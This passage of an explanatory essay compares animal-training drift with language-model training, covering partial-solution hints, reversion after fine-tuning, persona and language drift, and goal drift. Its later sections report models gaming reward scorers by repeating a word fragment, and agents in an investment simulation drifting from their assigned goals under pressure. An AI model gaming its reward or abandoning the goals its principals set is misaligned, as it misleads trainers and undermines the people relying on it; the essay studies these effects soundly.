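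Some of this loss may reflect less practice, since the easy problems made up about 80% of the mixture. Qu and colleagues also attribute it to interference, in which training keeps improving what already earns reward and this hinders learning of what does not. They supported this with a smaller experiment that paired one hard problem with an easy one that was either related or unrelated to it. The unrelated problem slowed learning of the hard one much more than the related problem did, although the model found the two easy problems about equally difficult. Less practice on the hard problem would not explain that difference.

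### Starting from part of a solution

Engineers can also keep the hard problem and give the model the beginning of a correct solution. In the previous section's example of a problem with twenty steps, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million tries. If it starts with the first fifteen steps done, it has five left and succeeds about once in 32 tries. A group of eight answers then has a 22% chance of including at least one success that training can reinforce.

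Real problems are less regular. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model longer and longer beginnings of correct solutions to five problems. Its accuracy stayed near zero until the part it was given included a key idea, such as a useful theorem, and then jumped. The model could complete the solution once it had the idea, but was very unlikely to think of the idea itself.

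For their main experiment, Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a Llama model with eight billion weights had not solved in 512 tries. They then kept sampling from the same model until it had produced one correct solution to each problem. Its chance of success was therefore tiny but not zero, like that of a rat that hardly ever presses the lever. They cut each solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, and trained the model both to finish these partial solutions and to solve the original problems from the beginning. The training rewarded the model only for how it continued, not for the part it had been given.

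They tested the model on the original problems without any help. Its accuracy was more than three times that of the best alternative, a difference of 45 percentage points. That alternative was to train the model to predict the complete solutions first and then use ordinary reward. The comparison was for the same amount of computing, including what was used to find the solutions.

The model might have learned the answers to these problems, so performance on other problems is a better test of skill. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition not used in training, the method raised single-attempt accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3%.

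Training only on partial solutions still helped the model solve problems from the start. The model first got better at continuing from points near those it had practiced, then from earlier points, and finally from the start. This took much longer when it had practiced only on very long partial solutions. Because the model uses the same weights to start and finish a solution, learning to finish one can also change how it starts one.

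On one problem, the model moved away from the method it had been shown. More than half of the partial solutions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its continuations. During training it gradually replaced it with another theorem that had appeared in fewer than 2% of them. The same change appeared when the model solved the problem without help. This is a single problem, and Setlur and colleagues tracked the methods only by searching for keywords, but it suggests that a partial solution can get a model started without determining how it will eventually solve the problem.

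### Does the model come to depend on the help?

Setlur and colleagues used solutions that the model had eventually found by itself. Qu and colleagues instead used the beginnings of solutions written by people. For each problem, they looked for the shortest beginning that let the model succeed at least once, and told the model to build on it. Half of the hard problems in training came with this guidance. The table shows the percentage of hard problems that the models then solved without guidance.

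| Training problems | Ordinary reward, one try | With guidance in training, one try | Ordinary reward, 16 tries | With guidance in training, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6 | 15.5 | 32.9 | 42.5 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 14.3 | 23.8 | 38.9 |
| Hard and about 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 14.0 | 25.1 | 36.4 |

Before training, the model solved 0.6% of the problems on one try and 7.4% in 16 tries, even though it had failed all of them in 128 earlier tries. So "unsolvable" was only a rough description, and the occasional successes explain how ordinary reward could work at all. When the model trained only on hard problems, guidance improved its accuracy on one try by two percentage points. Guidance mattered much more when the mixture included easy problems, which is closer to how developers usually train.

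The human solutions were useful as a starting point, but when Qu and colleagues trained the model to predict them in full, it solved only 2% of the hard problems on one try, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. People write solutions in a very different style from the model's own long reasoning, and imitating them seems to have disrupted that reasoning. The worked examples that helped models in other experiments mostly came from other language models.

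An animal trained with a prompt may learn to wait for it. Qu and colleagues produced a similar effect in a model by changing one instruction. They told the model to continue from a partial solution without repeating or referring to any of that solution. The model then did better on problems when it was given a partial solution and worse on the same problems without one. Under the original instruction, it had often gone back over the given steps, so it also practiced reasoning from near the beginning of the problem. This helped later, when it had to start by itself.

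## Language models that revert after training

The Brelands' pigs went back to rooting while they could still earn food by carrying coins. Language models can also go back to older behavior. Some do so when someone trains them on something else after their original training has ended, and others during a long conversation, when their weights stay the same. To match instinctive drift, a model would have to revert while its trainers were still rewarding the trained behavior, and lose reward by reverting.

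### Training a model back

A model's weights don't change once training stops, so for the model to revert, someone has to train it again.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why further training so easily undoes the effects of alignment training, which makes a model behave as its developers intend. They propose that models are elastic, meaning that they resist moving away from the behavior they learned in pretraining and rebound toward it when disturbed.

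To measure resistance, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, and saved a copy of each model after each third of the examples. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. In all 27 comparisons, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, was lower when a later copy learned from an earlier one. With Llama2-7B and one set of instructions, the loss was 0.159 when the second copy learned from the first and 0.202 when the first learned from the second. But the copies were trained on different answers, and the earlier copy's answers may have been easier to predict.

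To measure rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and then unsafe answers. Models with more positive or safe training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behavior.

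Some decline was inevitable because the second stage taught the models to do the opposite of the first. More surprisingly, extra training in the first stage lowered a model's scores after the second. However, the scores measured sentiment and safety, not similarity to the pretrained model. A model trained on negative reviews could become more negative than it was before any fine-tuning.

### The compression argument

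Ji and colleagues explain elasticity by treating a model as a way to compress text. If a model gives a text the probability p, a computer can use the model to store that text in about −log₂ p bits, so a text with a probability of one in eight takes about three bits. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes, and a model of limited size does best by storing the largest body of text efficiently.

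Let |D₁| be the amount of pretraining text and |D₂| the much smaller amount of alignment text. Ji and colleagues prove that when a small third set of text disturbs the model, its compression of the other two sets changes roughly in inverse proportion to their size:

(change for D₂) / (change for D₁) ≈ |D₁| / |D₂|.

If a model were trained on a trillion pieces of pretraining text and ten million of alignment text, its alignment behavior would change about 100,000 times as much as its pretraining behavior. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the softer one stretches further under the same force.

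The theorem describes a model that fits all three sets of text at once, but developers train in stages and usually leave the pretraining text out of the later ones. Training on the new data therefore does not necessarily move the model back toward the pretraining text. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution of answers within each set, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation.

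Ji and colleagues' experiments on model size fit the theory. Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights all got worse under negative training, and the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. Copies of TinyLlama, a small model, were saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion pieces of pretraining text, and those with more pretraining showed the same pattern. But larger models and those with more pretraining may just learn faster from any examples, since Ji and colleagues report that the larger models responded more strongly to positive as well as negative data.

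### Old behavior that survives

This kind of reversion resembles extinction more than drift. Alignment suppresses some of what a model learned in pretraining, much as extinction suppresses a rat's lever pressing, and later training can bring the old behavior back.

An animal's extinguished behavior can return after time away (spontaneous recovery, as in Pavlov's dog), when the surroundings change (renewal), or when a newer behavior stops earning a reward (resurgence). Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, tested spontaneous recovery and resurgence in 80 students who played a computer game. The students learned to shoot down planes by clicking one key. Then that key stopped working and a second one worked instead. They went back to the first key more often after a 48-hour break or when the second key stopped working too, and most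 often when both happened.

The old behavior can return in some detail. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes rats that learned to press the middle of seven levers and also pressed its neighbors to some extent. Experimenters then rewarded them for pulling a chain instead. When chain pulling also stopped earning food, the rats pressed the levers again, spreading their presses around the middle one much as before. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, a review, concludes that extinction inhibits a response in a particular setting without erasing the original learning.

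Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found something similar in small models. They invented a grammar with six ways to expand each symbol, trained models on text that used all six, and then continued training on text that used only three. The models quickly stopped producing the other three, although nothing explicitly penalized those forms. But when the unused forms appeared, the models could still interpret them and predict what came next. The models lost this ability only after training for orders of magnitude longer.

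The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. The time needed to suppress the old forms was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time needed to lose the understanding was inversely proportional to its square, so halving the rate would double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of understanding to random changes that accumulate in the weights. They saw a similar gap in a model that learned two languages and was then trained on only one.

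Later training doesn't always move a model back toward its pretrained behavior, though. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained copies of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct solutions the model had written to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Sheikh then trained both on unrelated material. The table shows the percentage of test problems each copy solved when made to reason before answering.

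| Model | Before the later stage | After one pass of ordinary instructions | After harsher training on instructions | After harsher training on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Repeated solutions | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Solutions seen once | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

The copy that saw repeated solutions became much worse than the base model, which could already solve these problems, so it had not reverted to the base model's behavior. After the harsher training on instructions, five updates on 160 new solutions were enough to close 98% of the gap with the other copy. Twenty updates on chat answers with almost no mathematics, written in the same reasoning format, worked just as well. Sheikh concludes that the later stage had suppressed the reasoning rather than erased it. However, Sheikh trained only a small set of added weights and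 left the original ones unchanged, so complete erasure was never possible.

One of Sheikh's results resembles renewal, in that a small change in the setting brought back an old behavior. After the harsher training on instructions, even the base model no longer reasoned on its own, and it solved at most about a third of the problems. When Sheikh started its answers with the marker that opens reasoning, it solved 95.6%.

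Some apparent reversion may not be specific to the earlier training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports on models that had been trained to follow certain cues less often. After 125 steps of training on harmless instructions, they followed cues more again, but the original model, which had never had the corrective training, also followed cues more after the same steps. Once the original model's increase was subtracted, none of the Gemma models showed a clear relapse. Ji and colleagues' rebound experiments would be easier to interpret with a similar comparison.

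Models also seem to lack spontaneous recovery. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025) tested simplified networks that update an internal memory as they read, so a conditioning experiment can take place within a single text. Under one learning rule, presenting the signal without the reward removed 97% of the learned response. None of the networks recovered the response after a delay.

### Changes during a conversation

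A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but earlier messages can change its behavior because it reads them before each reply. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with four models from 2024 that managed an imaginary investment fund. Each model had a goal, such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news stories and emails that put pressure on it to pursue a competing goal, such as profit, without directly telling it to switch.

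The drift score compared each run with one that had no such pressure. If a model put 80% of its money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the models drifted from profit toward emissions, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and from emissions toward profit, with scores of 0.25 to 0.37. Since they drifted in both directions, they were not reverting to a single default goal. Telling them emphatically to ignore everything but the assigned goal greatly reduced the drift.

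The models drifted more in another version, where they pursued profit for a set period and then had to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. The models more often erred by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying new ones.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the models drifted because the original instruction was too far back in the text. They replaced the profit period with one repeated word fragment of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. Next they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings. The more of these random replies the text contained, the worse the models later did at their real task. This suggests that the models were continuing the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations between this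 test and the original drift were not statistically significant.

Newer models resist the pressure better but can still pick up another model's drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds, but several continued in the wrong direction when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. The tendency to continue a pattern probably comes from pretraining, because continuing patterns helps to predict text, but the direction of the drift came from the conversation.

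Models can also leave the helpful assistant character that developers train them to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models playing 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard. They compared the average activity for these roles with that for the usual assistant to build a scale of how assistant-like a model was at any moment. In conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

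A model's position on the scale depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The pigs' rooting, by contrast, grew over weeks while the task stayed the same. The assistant character also draws on pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activity of two base models toward the assistant end of the scale, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. A model that stops acting like an assistant may therefore be switching from one character learned from text to another.

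Much longer sessions can change how a model behaves, even during coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations and found that some drifted substantially from their usual manner, though answers to plain factual questions hardly changed. Adding a single anchor largely restored that manner, which suggests the models had not lost it.

In this group, the reversion closest to instinctive drift happened when users assigned models an unusual personality. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models over 100 turns after instructing them to be sarcastic or cold, and all three gradually moved back toward their normal style. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns, and each kind of model ended up with its own way of talking, whatever the topic. Unlike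 an instinct, however, a model's normal style comes partly from its later training. Nobody was rewarding the models for keeping the assigned personality, so they lost nothing by reverting, whereas the pigs' drift delayed their food.

### When the reward continues

The clearest study of drift during reward training describes a change in the other direction. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examined why models that earn reward for correct final answers sometimes write reasoning that people find strange or unreadable. They define language drift as the average distance between the way people would answer a question and the way the model does:

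LD(π) = the average, over questions x, of D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)).

Here P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, π is the model's distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model assigns less probability to what people would write.

Suppose people always solve a problem by method A, but an odd method B also gives the right answer. The divergence is −ln π(A), which is 0.69 if the model uses A half the time, 4.6 if it uses A once in a hundred tries, and 13.8 if it uses A once in a million. The model earns full reward in each case, so the reward does not limit the drift. Training on human examples does limit it, because the loss on those examples would rise with the divergence.

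Sullivan and Koller compared reward training with training on worked examples in three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, using grade-school mathematics problems. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed parts of it to other models, without the question, and had them guess the final answer. The Llama and Gemma models wrote reasoning that was harder to follow after reward training than after training on worked examples. The Qwen model showed almost no difference.

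They attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, while Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. This is plausible, but Qwen differs from the other two in many ways, and the experiment used only one set of problems. In the same experiment, separate copies of Llama or Gemma trained with rewards had more trouble following one another's reasoning than copies trained on examples. Unlike the Brelands' pigs, which all took up rooting, each reward-trained copy seems to have developed its own peculiar language.

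Language drift therefore takes a model away from what it learned in pretraining, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the model's reward and may even improve its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing the mixing made the reasoning easier to read but lowered the model's performance.

They also prove that any fixed limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But drift need not make reasoning harder to read, because their definition covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. A model that becomes more reliably correct than people counts as drifting even if its reasoning stays perfectly clear.

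A brief search found no case in which a pretrained habit grew during reward training even though it lowered the reward. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, one pretrained habit weakened instead. Before reward training, the models often answered a question, then invented new questions and answered those too. The scorer counted only the last answer, so this habit lowered their reward. Qwen learned to stop after its first answer, as an animal trainer would expect from ordinary reinforcement, and this change accounted for about two-thirds of its improvement.

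### Why cheating is not drift

A model that cheats may seem to be drifting, because in both cases the trainer doesn't get the intended behavior. Sullivan and Koller mention models that learned to repeat one word fragment because a program that rated the sentiment of their text gave the repetition high scores, but they left such cases out of their analysis. The cyclist that rode in circles also collected reward for something its trainers didn't want.

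Reward explains these behaviors, but not why the Brelands' chickens dragged capsules into their cage. Correcting the scorer should make cheating less common, but there is no equivalent error to correct in instinctive drift, because the animal already loses food when it performs the unwanted act.

### What could push a model toward old habits

In Dayan and colleagues' model, expecting food pushes the pigeon to peck. Some methods for training language models also estimate how much reward to expect from a question. But they subtract this estimate from the score of every answer to the question, so the estimate, unlike the pigeon's expectation of food, doesn't favor one response over another.

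Another possibility is the penalty that many developers add to keep a model close to its base model. With this penalty, the best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the base model's probability, r(y) is the reward, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the base model follows an old habit 90% of the time and gives the rewarded answer 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for the habit. If β is 1, the best policy gives the rewarded answer only 23% of the time. If β is 0.2, it does so 94% of the time. The penalty can therefore preserve an old habit that costs reward. But the balance stays the same for as long as the reward and the penalty do, so it does not explain why a habit would return after the model had mastered the task.

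Clipping is a better candidate because it favors whatever a model already does most. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to this safeguard. In their experiment, Qwen wrote code more often, but doing so did not reduce its reward. Clipping might still make a common habit grow if the habit reduced reward only slightly.

Something like drift could also occur on part of a task. Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, a habit that is rewarded on most problems could spread to a few where it does harm. Trainers might not notice, because the average reward could keep rising.

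Researchers could test for drift by choosing a common habit of a base model, such as adding new questions after an answer, and rewarding the model only when it avoids the habit. Once the model reliably avoided it, they would continue the same training for much longer, since the pigs worked well for weeks before they slowed down. If the habit came back and the reward fell, they could repeat the training without clipping or with different practice problems to find the cause. They would also need to test base models with different habits to see whether each one went back to its own.
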